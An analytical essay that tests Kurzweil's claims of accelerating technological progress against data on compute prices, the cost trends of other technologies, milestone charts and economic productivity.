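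*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that computing was still on Kurzweil's curve in 2023. Its evidence is the AMD RX 7600, a graphics card that then cost $269.99 and had a theoretical peak speed of 21.4 trillion calculations per second at single precision (32 bits per number). That is 7.9 × 10^13 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 dollars, about 1/140 of what the formula gives.

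Adjusting prices to 2000 dollars would reduce the gap to about 80. On the other hand, a graphics card is only part of a computer, and Kurzweil's chart shows whole machines. In Nordhaus's example from 2005, the processor cost $218 and the whole computer cost $809.

The card looks as if it were on the curve because the chart climbs through about nineteen powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so a hundredfold shortfall takes up only a tenth of its height. The blog post with the updated chart overstates growth when it reports that computing power per dollar has doubled every year for 35 years. Kurzweil dated the first million instructions per second for $1,000 to about 1990. Yearly doubling since then would have produced nearly 10^16 by 2023, about a hundred times what the card offered.

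Kurzweil could defend his projections after 2000 by pointing out that they assume the kind of calculation a neural network performs. He expected such calculations to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, particularly on partly analogue circuits. If conventional calculations should therefore lag the formula by a factor of 100, the RX 7600 falls short of the adjusted projection by a factor of only 1.4. In year-2000 dollars, it would be slightly ahead.

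But the allowance removes the acceleration that the formula was supposed to predict. Kurzweil fitted the formula to conventional machines without the allowance, and it gives 10^9.4 for 2000. To get from there to the reduced target of 10^14 in 2023, conventional computing only had to double every eighteen months. That is plain exponential growth, and it is slower than the rate the formula gives for 2000 itself.

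The assumption can also be checked against real chips. Neural networks can work with less precise arithmetic, so manufacturers have added circuits that use 16 or 8 bits per number. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the Nvidia RTX 4090, a $1,600 card, can do about 83 trillion calculations per second at 32 bits and 661 trillion at 8 bits in its specialised circuits. This makes neural calculations on the card about eight times cheaper than conventional ones. Skipping some of the zeros in a network can double that advantage to about 16 times, which is still far below 100.

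Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives more recent figures for performance per dollar. The highest is 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, for Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for neural networks. If an 8-bit calculation counts as eight bit-operations, this is 4.5 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000.

| Processor | Precision | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from formula | Shortfall after allowance of 100 |
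|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600 | 32-bit | 7.9 × 10^13 | 140-fold (2023) | 1.4-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 210-fold (2023) | 2.1-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26-fold (2023) | does not apply |
| Google TPU v6e | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 240-fold (2026) | does not apply |

The first three rows use 2023 dollars, and Epoch AI gives its price comparisons in 2025 dollars. The allowance does not apply to the 8-bit figures because they already count the simpler calculations Kurzweil had in mind. If the RX 7600's figure for conventional calculations has since improved by 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for AI chips, the shortfall in 2026 would be about 420-fold, or 4-fold with the allowance.

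### Growth since 2000

Comparing growth rates avoids most of these difficulties, because any method of counting calculations will do as long as it is used throughout. The revised chart in the 2024 book starts in 1939 and ends with a Google processor that offers 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. Kurzweil reports an 11,200-fold improvement over the eighteen years after 2005, while his 2001 formula gives about 220,000-fold for the same period. His own data show growth falling behind the old curve by a factor of 20, and the sixteen-month doubling time he now quotes is longer than the one the formula gives for 2000.

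AI chips have recently improved more slowly still. Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate it doubles about every 1.7 years, or every 1.4 to 2.3 years across the interval. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which is also roughly 49 percent a year if we count nine years between them. Kurzweil's formula gives a gain of more than 700-fold for those nine years.

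Sandberg and Bostrom found nearly the same rate in 2008. According to AI Impacts, they estimated that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, which is also a doubling time of 1.7 years. The bend that Nagy and colleagues detected in the historical data does not seem to have continued into this century.

Ordinary processors began improving more slowly for a physical reason. Zhang (2022) explains in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* that until about 2005, each new generation ran at a clock speed about 40 percent higher, and better designs using the extra transistors added another 41 percent, together doubling performance. Then clock speeds almost stopped rising, and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can be divided among them. Zhang finds that transistor density now takes more than three years to double,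 and fits its growth with a curve that rises more slowly than an exponential.

Most of the work in a neural network can be split up and done in parallel, so graphics processors and other parallel chips suited it well. The move to these chips looks like the paradigm shift that Kurzweil's theory calls for, although he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. Growth stayed exponential as the new kind of processor took over from the slowing older kind, but the doubling time did not resume shrinking.

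The LessWrong post addresses this objection in advance, arguing that recent data capture only the flattening part of the graphics processor's S-curve and that the next paradigm will return computing to the long-term trend. It forecasts something closer to a 1,000-fold improvement between 2023 and 2030 if the trend holds, and about tenfold if growth is only exponential. (Kurzweil's own formula gives about 260-fold.) At 49 percent a year the improvement would be about 16-fold, so computing has so far stayed much closer to the lower forecast. A new paradigm could still arrive before 2030, but progress would then have to speed up sharply to reach the higher one.

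In the comments, critics of the post raised physical limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The post's author replied that the curve concerns price, and that mass production could make chips cheaper even if they stopped getting faster. This is possible, but Epoch AI attributes the gains largely to more powerful chips, and chip prices have risen. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did and is roughly 200 times as powerful.

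The choice of measure affects these rates too. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares chips at 32-bit precision, in 2024 dollars. This keeps the comparison consistent over time but leaves out the gains from 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, which matter most for AI. None of the hardware series includes software improvements, so the price of using an AI model can fall much faster than the price of calculation.

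Price-performance can get worse while the technology improves, because it depends on what sellers can charge. Epoch AI notes that most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, whose high profit margins mean that the average buyer gets less performance per dollar than the best chip would provide. Shortages also push up the price of unchanged hardware, as happened in 2026 when AI data centres were competing for scarce memory and processors. If a shortage doubles the price of a chip, it cancels about 21 months of progress at the recent rate. A comparison based on launch prices would not include that increase.

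## Do the costs of other technologies fall exponentially?

The price records of other technologies can show whether computing is typical. Researchers usually compare such records with two formulas. The generalized Moore's law holds that cost changes at a constant rate over time:

p(t) = p₀e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the rate of change, which is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, relates cost to experience instead. If Z is the number of units ever made, then

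p = cZ^ω

where c is a constant and ω is negative. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^ω. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate ω at −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by about 23 percent.

The two laws make the same prediction whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. If Z = Z₀e^(rt), substituting it into Wright's law gives

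p = cZ₀^ω e^(ωrt)

which is the generalized Moore's law with μ = ωr. Cumulative production of solar panels grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year, and −0.38 × 0.318 = −0.121, which matches the rate at which their price fell. A record like this can't reveal whether the price fell because time passed or because factories made more panels. Most records are like this, because adding up production over many years smooths out the ups and downs of each year's output.

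The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing. If manufacturers held the annual output of solar panels constant for twenty years, the price would still fall by 91 percent under the generalized Moore's law, but by only about half under Wright's law. So if Wright's law is right, a capability that only a few organisations ever build may get cheaper very slowly.

Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the direction of causation between production and cost, since lower prices also increase sales. Wartime production is a better test because governments order weapons to win the war, not because weapons have become cheap. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War which found that growing production experience and the passage of time contributed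 about equally to the fall in costs.

### Tests on past prices

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws using cost and production data for 62 technologies. It tested them by hindcasting, which means using only earlier data to forecast costs that are already on record. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was "not far behind" (summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019).

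Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with a different statistical model. For the Wright's law forecasts, they used the amount of each product that manufacturers actually went on to make, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. When one law's cost forecast was too low, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

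*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) contains the largest set of rates based directly on prices and costs. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. The table converts some of their rates into halving times. Its last column uses the earlier example of a capability that costs $1 billion and must become 100,000 times cheaper before many individuals can afford it.

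| Technology | Change in cost per year | Halving time | Time to become 100,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months | 14 years |
| Hard disks | −44% | 1.2 years | 20 years |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years | 23 years |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −36% | 1.5 years | 26 years |
| Laser diodes | −30% | 1.9 years | 32 years |
| Polyester fibre | −11% | 5.8 years | 96 years |
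| Solar panels | −10% | 6.9 years | 115 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −4% | 17 years | 290 years |
| Aluminium | −2% | 35 years | 580 years |
| Crude oil | no significant trend | none | never |

The first five technologies in the table all halve in cost in less than two years, while the other 48 that Farmer and Lafond kept all take more than five. Most of the 48 are chemicals, metals, energy technologies and household goods. A price that falls by 5 percent a year is falling exponentially, but it would take more than two centuries to make a billion-dollar capability affordable for individuals.

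This pattern supports the broader version of Kurzweil's law, which covers information technologies. The five fast technologies all store, process, transmit or read information, and Farmer and Lafond did not choose them to support Kurzweil. Black-and-white televisions are an exception, since they also carry information but their price fell by only about 7 percent a year. However, Farmer and Lafond's television prices don't account for improvements in quality, so they understate progress. The strongest version of the law, which covers all technology, fits the data much less well. Many technologies improve exponentially, but at a small fraction of computing's speed, and some don't improve at all.

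### How uncertain are the forecasts?

An exponential trend is only useful for forecasting if it lasts. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In this model, shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price by 20 percent, the next forecast starts from the higher price and does not expect it to return to the old trend line. Errors therefore build up with time. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, the variance of the error in y is

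K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from misjudging the drift, an error that grows in proportion to the length of the forecast and so contributes its square to the variance.

In practice a good year tends to follow a good year, so Farmer and Lafond add a parameter θ for the part of each shock that carries over into the next year. The variance becomes

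K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

For solar panels they use μ = −0.10, K = 0.15, m = 33 and θ = 0.63. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Five years ahead, the formula gives a variance of 0.22, or a standard deviation of 0.47. Twenty years ahead, the standard deviation is 1.16. Going two standard deviations either side of the central forecast gives a range that should contain the true price about 95 percent of the time:

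| Forecast from 2013 | Central forecast | 95 percent range | Chance that the price has not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years ahead | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 14% |
| 20 years ahead | $0.11 | $0.01 to $1.12 | 4% |

After twenty years, the top of the forecast range is about a hundred times the bottom. Forecasters can predict the direction of change fairly safely, but not when solar panels will reach a given price.

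Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically, but their trend is so strong that the variation matters less. For transistors (μ = −0.50, K = 0.24), the same formula gives a fall in cost of between 600-fold and 800,000-fold over twenty years. Even a 600-fold fall would let a small company buy what a large one can afford today. But a forecast that names the year this will happen, as Kurzweil's often do, is much more precise than the price record can support.

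Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years, each based on six years of prices. The errors grew with the length of the forecast almost exactly as the formula predicts. They chose θ to fit the size of the errors, but one value worked for nearly all forecast lengths, which is good evidence for the model.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in hindcasts up to eleven years ahead, but they found some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast over longer periods. This evidence is weak because few technologies have records long enough for the test. It is still a reason for caution about forecasts that extend a trend for several decades, which matter most for the spread of expensive capabilities.

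### Why some technologies improve faster

Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, has led separate research that measures performance, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram, instead of cost alone. His group collected long records for 28 technologies. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) report that the rates of improvement range from 3 to 65 percent a year and propose a model to explain the differences.

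In their model, inventors produce new ideas by combining existing ones, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. All technologies draw on this stock, but some make better use of it, partly because their parts interact less. If changing one component means redesigning several others, many good ideas never make it into the product. Engineers can divide a computer chip into fairly independent parts because it handles information, but an engine's parts must match one another closely because it has to transmit power. Waste heat and corrosion complicate the design further.

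The other reason is how performance changes with size. Doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts costs by about 40 percent, but furnaces can't keep doubling forever. Chips improve as their components get smaller, and engineers have shrunk those components many times.

This explanation is plausible, but interactions between parts cannot fully explain which technologies improve most slowly. Singh and colleagues find that these include candles, clothes hangers and hammocks, which have very few parts. Perhaps such simple objects offer little to redesign, or changing their size cannot make them much better.

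Singh and colleagues tried to estimate a rate of improvement for every technology with a substantial number of patents. They grouped 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 by function and body of knowledge. The 1,757 groups with at least 100 patents contained 97 percent of the total. For each group, they calculated how central its patents were in the citation network, meaning how often those patents lay on the paths that connect earlier inventions to later ones. In earlier work on 30 technologies with measured rates, a similar measure of centrality had predicted improvement well, with a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate.

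The average estimate was 19 percent a year, but a few very fast technologies raise this average. More than 60 percent of the groups improved by less than 12.5 percent a year. Only 201, or about one in nine, exceeded the 36.5 percent that Singh and colleagues give for integrated circuits. The twenty fastest all involved software, and the fastest of these, managing computer networks, improved by 229 percent a year. Non-explosive weapons, such as batons and Tasers, were among the slowest at 2.8 percent.

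The highest estimates are the least certain. Researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, and the highest measured rate that Basnet and Magee report is 65 percent, so a figure of 229 percent extends the formula far beyond the measured rates. The estimate for a broad category can also be much lower than the rate for a technology within it. Singh and colleagues estimate 5.6 percent a year for a large group of patents on making, detecting and copying biological molecules, although the cost of DNA sequencing fell ten times as fast. Their survey is better evidence that most technologies improve slowly than that any particular one does.

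### Costs that stayed flat or rose

The cost of coal-fired electricity fell for most of a century and then stopped falling. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006, adjusted for inflation. Between 1902 and 1970, the cost fell by 90 percent, from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour to 3 cents. By 2006 it had risen to nearly 5 cents.

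A forecaster in 1970 would have had 68 years of data showing a decline of 3.4 percent a year. Extending that trend to 2006 gives a cost of about 0.9 cents, less than a fifth of the true figure, so the long record would have made the forecaster overconfident.

McNerney and colleagues attributed more than half of the fall in cost before 1970 to burning coal more efficiently. The earliest plants turned less than 3 percent of the coal's energy into electricity. By 1960 the average was over 30 percent, and it stayed there because the heat cycle these plants use has a theoretical limit of around 46 percent and getting closer to it costs too much. Another quarter of the fall came from running plants for more hours of the year, which also has an obvious limit.

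After 1970, construction accounted for most of the increase. The cost of building a plant of a given capacity doubled in less than twenty years. New pollution controls were part of the reason, but McNerney and colleagues cite estimates that sulphur scrubbers added only about 15 percent to the cost of a plant and cooling towers 6 percent. Plants also took longer to build and became smaller. Economists who studied the increase could not fully explain it.

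The price of coal has no long-term trend. After inflation, it costs about as much as in 1890. According to Farmer and Lafond, the same is true of more than a hundred minerals, whose prices all changed less than tenfold over a century. Since fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of coal-fired electricity, free power stations would cut the total by at most 60 percent. The same kind of limit applies to any capability that combines a rapidly improving component with one that isn't improving. If half the original cost of a weapon is materials and skilled labour at constant prices, the weapon will never cost less than half as much as it did, even if it contains a computer that halves in price every two years.

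Nuclear electricity in the United States became more expensive almost from the start. Farmer and Lafond describe costs rising by a factor of two or three over several decades, though they varied a lot between plants. Their fitted trend is much steeper, at about 14 percent a year, but it uses only twenty years of erratic data. Expert forecasts did no better than trend lines here, since for several decades they were about a third of the actual cost.

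A kilowatt-hour from coal or nuclear power is close to a fixed capability, because the buyer got nearly the same thing in 2006 as in 1970. Some of the extra cost paid for making the electricity cleaner and safer. Even so, both cases show that the cost of a fixed capability can rise for decades in a rich country with plenty of engineers.

Costs have also risen at the frontier, the best that anyone can do at the time. In 2012 the drug industry analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). The aerospace executive Norman Augustine observed that the price of a combat aircraft rose about fourfold every ten years, and joked that in 2054 the whole American defence budget would buy one plane. An old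 rule of thumb in the chip industry is that the cost of a new factory doubles about every four years.

These trends measure the cost of new drugs, fighters and chip factories, and they don't imply that existing capabilities are getting more expensive. Each new drug has to improve on the drugs that doctors already prescribe, but once a patent expires, other companies can often sell copies cheaply. A new fighter has to beat the latest air defences, and Augustine's trend doesn't measure what it would cost to build another 1960s fighter today. Chip factories became more expensive while the transistors they produced became about 39 percent cheaper every year. Almost anyone can buy a chip, even though very few companies can afford the factory that makes it.

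For a less resourced actor, the cost of a fixed capability usually matters more than the cost at the frontier, because a small group that wants to do harm does not need the most advanced technology. Rising costs at the frontier therefore give little reassurance. But even if the price of the finished product falls, buyers may still be unable to make it themselves. If only a few large companies sell it, they can refuse to sell, and governments can stop them from selling.

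### Missing failures

Technologies that fail early rarely leave a long series of prices. Farmer and Lafond needed six years of data to make a forecast and at least one more to check it, so they could not include a technology abandoned after five years. They took most of their data from earlier publications, mainly according to what was available. Lafond and colleagues, who used much of the same data, admit that it probably has "a strong sample bias" because it consists of examples from the literature on experience curves.

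Many of the examples are chemicals, and those records come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. They end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the price of energy and of the oil from which many of these chemicals are made. The data can't show whether the chemicals' costs kept falling at the same rate afterward.

Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 technologies that had not improved significantly, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, sugar and maize, explaining that they were interested in technologies that improve. But they judged each technology on its entire record, including the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster in 1980 could not have known which technologies to leave out. The hindcasts therefore measure how well the method works for technologies that went on to improve, and it would probably have done worse on technologies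 picked without hindsight.

A technology could fail the test without being stagnant. The cost of Brazilian ethanol, for instance, fell by about 5 percent a year, but so unevenly that the trend could have been chance. Still, a fifth of the technologies showed no clear improvement, and the share is probably higher among all the technologies that people have tried to develop, because the collection over-represented successful ones.

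To see whether their results depended on a few technologies, Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time leaving out a random half of the data. The forecast errors grew in much the same way. This is reassuring about the technologies in the collection, but the test can't correct for the absence of others. They also argue that better data, with units that kept the same meaning over time, would make the forecasts more accurate. That may be true, but better measurement wouldn't correct for how the technologies were selected.

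Singh and colleagues come closest to a complete list of technologies, because inventors patent slow and obscure technologies as well as famous ones. However, they calibrated their estimates on 30 technologies with good performance records, so the selection problem still affects their results. Their formula is an exponential function, so it produces only positive rates, and the performance records behind it count only new bests. It can identify a technology that improves slowly, but it would give a positive rate even to one that had become steadily more expensive, as nuclear electricity did.

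## Is technological progress as a whole speeding up?

If the strongest version of Kurzweil's law is right, weapons and medicine should be speeding up along with computing, even where the price record of a particular technology shows slow progress. Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots milestones from the first life on Earth to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, so milestones seem to arrive faster and faster.

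A list of milestones can produce this line even when progress is steady, because people remember the recent past in finer detail. Imagine a town where one notable thing has happened every year for centuries, and a resident who wrote down its milestones in 2000:

| Milestone | Years ago | Years until the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Church | 800 | 400 |
| Great fire | 400 | 200 |
| Stone bridge | 200 | 100 |
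| Railway station | 100 | 50 |
| School | 50 | 26 |
| Shopping centre | 24 | 12 |
| Roundabout | 12 | 6 |
| Cinema closes | 6 | – |

Each gap is about half the milestone's age, so the milestones form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. But the town changed at a constant pace. The resident left out nearly everything that happened in the Middle Ages, and a resident making the same kind of list in 2800 would leave out the roundabout. A complete record, with one event every year, would give a flat line.

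### Where the milestones came from

Kurzweil based one version of the chart on data from the physicist Theodore Modis, who became one of his critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) says he collected 302 milestones from fifteen timelines, of which only twelve were independent. One timeline came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and another was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only one dated timeline, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", ran from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

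Modis then sorted the milestones into time intervals and treated each cluster as one "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28. His intervals were logarithmic, so they got narrower towards the present. Two events fifty years apart could therefore count as separate milestones in the twentieth century but not in the Stone Age. The town's list treated recent and older events in a similar way.

Modis himself raised the possibility that fading memory alone could explain the whole pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will.

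His main argument assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The amount of change is therefore inversely proportional to that time. When plotted against the milestones' position in the sequence, the change fits either an exponential or the rising side of a bell-shaped curve. A bell-shaped curve describes the growth rate of a logistic curve. The exponential version put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change by about 2023. The logistic version put them in 2033, 2078 and 2146.

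In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the milestones the exponential predicted never appeared. This counts against the exponential, although Modis both made the rival forecast and judges what qualifies as a milestone. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years before one was due on his logistic curve. By that paper's dates, the internet came 46 years after nuclear energy and the transistor, and AI came only 28 years after the internet. He still expects a slowdown, beginning with a cluster of inventions around 2050.

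Forecasts based on S-curves can also be wrong. In 2012 Modis thought internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but it has since passed 90 percent.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed the same milestones. He turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by the number of years, so a gap of a century becomes 0.01 milestones a year. The best fit was

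rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

which accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation. It gives about one milestone per thousand years in the first century and one per hundred years around 1829. This is hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite in 2029, and not the exponential growth that Kurzweil claimed.

Korotayev then analysed a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who used none of Modis's sources and chose mostly different events. He got an almost identical formula, with the singularity in 2027. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted the same kind of curve to world population, and that curve reaches infinity in November 2026.

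Korotayev was astonished by the agreement and took it as evidence of a real law, but he does not expect anything to become infinite. World population began to fall below von Foerster's curve in the early 1970s. He therefore sees the date as a turning point after which progress slows, and thinks the slowdown began decades before it. He has since told HSE University, where he works, that a singularity already occurred in 2018 and that a new wave of acceleration will start in 2030 and lead to another singularity around 2106.

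The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. In the town's list, each gap is half the milestone's age, so the rate is 2 / (2000 − year), which is nearly Korotayev's formula. Modis and Panov both compiled their lists within a few years of 2000, so uneven memory would also produce a singularity soon afterwards in both lists. Population is better evidence because population estimates don't depend on which events seem memorable. It supports acceleration over many centuries, followed by a slowdown since about 1970.

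*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, a date that has now passed.

### Economic growth

Economic output measures progress without relying on anyone's choice of milestones, and its growth accelerated over the long run. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* quotes estimates from *The Economist* that the world economy grew by 0.1 percent a year before 1700, 0.5 percent between 1700 and 1820, 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8 percent in the twentieth. Population growth accounts for part of this acceleration, but a model with a constant growth rate would miss it.

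The acceleration has not continued in the richest countries. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon found that output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014. France, Germany and Japan grew by 5 percent a year or more after the Second World War until 1973, partly by adopting American methods, but they have slowed down since.

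Gordon argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, transformed nearly every part of life, and that many of these gains could happen only once. A household that already has a washing machine and indoor plumbing gains much less from improved versions of them. In his view, computers have mainly changed communication, entertainment and the handling of information, and their effect on productivity was concentrated in the decade after 1994.

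His account of the past is stronger than his forecast that slow growth will continue. Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, quotes an anecdote in which the economist Simon Kuznets told his students that economists in 1850 thought recent progress had been too great to continue, and that economists at the end of the century thought the same. Science fiction writers made better predictions, but were still too pessimistic.

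Kling also proposed testing Kurzweil's view by whether output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level. Growth that fast would have outpaced the rising cost of pensions and health care. If the rate of productivity growth had doubled every decade, output per hour would have risen about sevenfold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) puts American output per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 now, a rise of 60 percent. The two amounts appear to be in dollars of different years, so the true rise is probably closer to 30 percent.

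The same review found a more modest claim in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

### Why faster computing need not mean faster growth

Computing can improve exponentially for decades without speeding up the economy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, explains this with an economy that produces two kinds of goods, information and everything else. Let their productivity grow at rates h₁ and h₂, and let *s* be the share of spending that goes to information. Leaving aside growth in labour and capital, total consumption grows at the rate

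s·h₁ + (1 − s)·h₂

The result depends on how *s* changes as information gets cheaper, which depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the relative price of information falls by 1 percent, people buy σ percent more of it relative to other goods. If σ is below 1, the extra purchases don't make up for the lower price, so the share of spending on information falls. In general, the ratio s/(1 − s) grows at the rate (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂).

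Suppose that productivity grows by 20 percent a year in information and 1 percent elsewhere, and that information starts with 5 percent of spending:

| Elasticity (σ) | Growth at the start | After 30 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 2.0% | 10% | 19% |

Technology improves at the same rate in every row. The slow sector limits overall growth when substitution is low, but growth rises sharply when substitution is high. Similarly, in production, if computers can replace workers easily enough, growth accelerates and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

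Nordhaus looked for signs of either process in American data. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reports that the share of spending on digital products was falling because their prices had collapsed, which suggests that buyers do not readily substitute them for other products. Neither productivity growth nor the fall in the price of capital goods was accelerating. According to Futurism, only two of his seven indicators pointed towards a singularity, namely the share of income going to capital and the share of information technology in the capital stock. At their recent pace, both would have taken about a century to reach the levels his model requires.

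Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021, but his data predate the recent growth of AI. He meant the tests as a "running scoreboard" that economists could update, and AI could change the result by making computers better substitutes for workers. His results are good evidence that no acceleration had begun in the period his data cover, but weaker evidence about the future.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

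Invention might be speeding up even though productivity growth is slow, if each invention has a smaller economic effect. In the Econlib discussion of Kling's essay, the economist Barkley Rosser pointed out that the number of patents had been accelerating for decades while productivity growth had barely changed.

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk measured how disruptive this growing output is. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from −1 to 1 according to how later work cited them. A paper scores close to 1 if later authors cite it without citing the older work it built on, because it seems to have replaced that work, and close to −1 if they cite both. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed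 about the same while the number of other papers grew, which lowered the average.

Critics think that much of the decline comes from gaps in the records. A paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because the database can't show later papers citing both it and its sources. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) found that such papers are much more common in the older data, often because the database had failed to capture their references. Without these papers, they found, the decline nearly disappears. Park and his colleagues replied that the decline remains after they adjust for missing references. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but neither side has found an increase. Research effort is rising steeply, so even a constant number of disruptive papers means fewer per researcher.

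### What the statistics miss

Kurzweil concedes in his 2024 book that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, but he argues that the figures leave out most of the value of information technology. The computer he used as a student at MIT cost $3.1 million in 1963, while a smartphone that is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. Free services add even less. He values people's time at the minimum wage to estimate that Facebook was worth $287 billion to its American users in 2020, and all social media over $1 trillion a year.

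Kurzweil is right that GDP misses this value, but the value is too small to hide an acceleration. A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of American GDP. Even if all of it appeared after 2004, it would have added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, while productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points, from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in the following decade. Kurzweil's estimate is also generous, because people who spend an hour on social media give up other entertainment, much of which was also free.

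The economist Chad Syverson (2017) compared the productivity slowdown with published estimates of what the internet is worth to consumers. By 2015 the slowdown was costing the United States roughly $3 trillion a year in output, well above those estimates.

Statisticians also miss improvements in quality. When a new product replaces an old one, they often assume that its price, adjusted for quality, changed in line with the prices of products that stayed on the market. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2019) estimated that this hid about half a percentage point of American growth a year between 1983 and 2013. But the error was nearly as large before the slowdown as after it, so correcting it leaves most of the slowdown in place. Earlier statistics also missed much of the value of electric light and antibiotics.

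### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

American economic growth has picked up recently. The Foundation for American Innovation noted in January 2026 that GDP growth had exceeded 3.5 percent in most quarters since Donald Trump returned to office. An opinion column at ArcaMax, apparently from 2026, reports that output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the previous year and at an annual rate of 4.4 percent in the latest quarter. The 2.1 percent figure is above the average since 2005 but below the average between 1920 and 1970.

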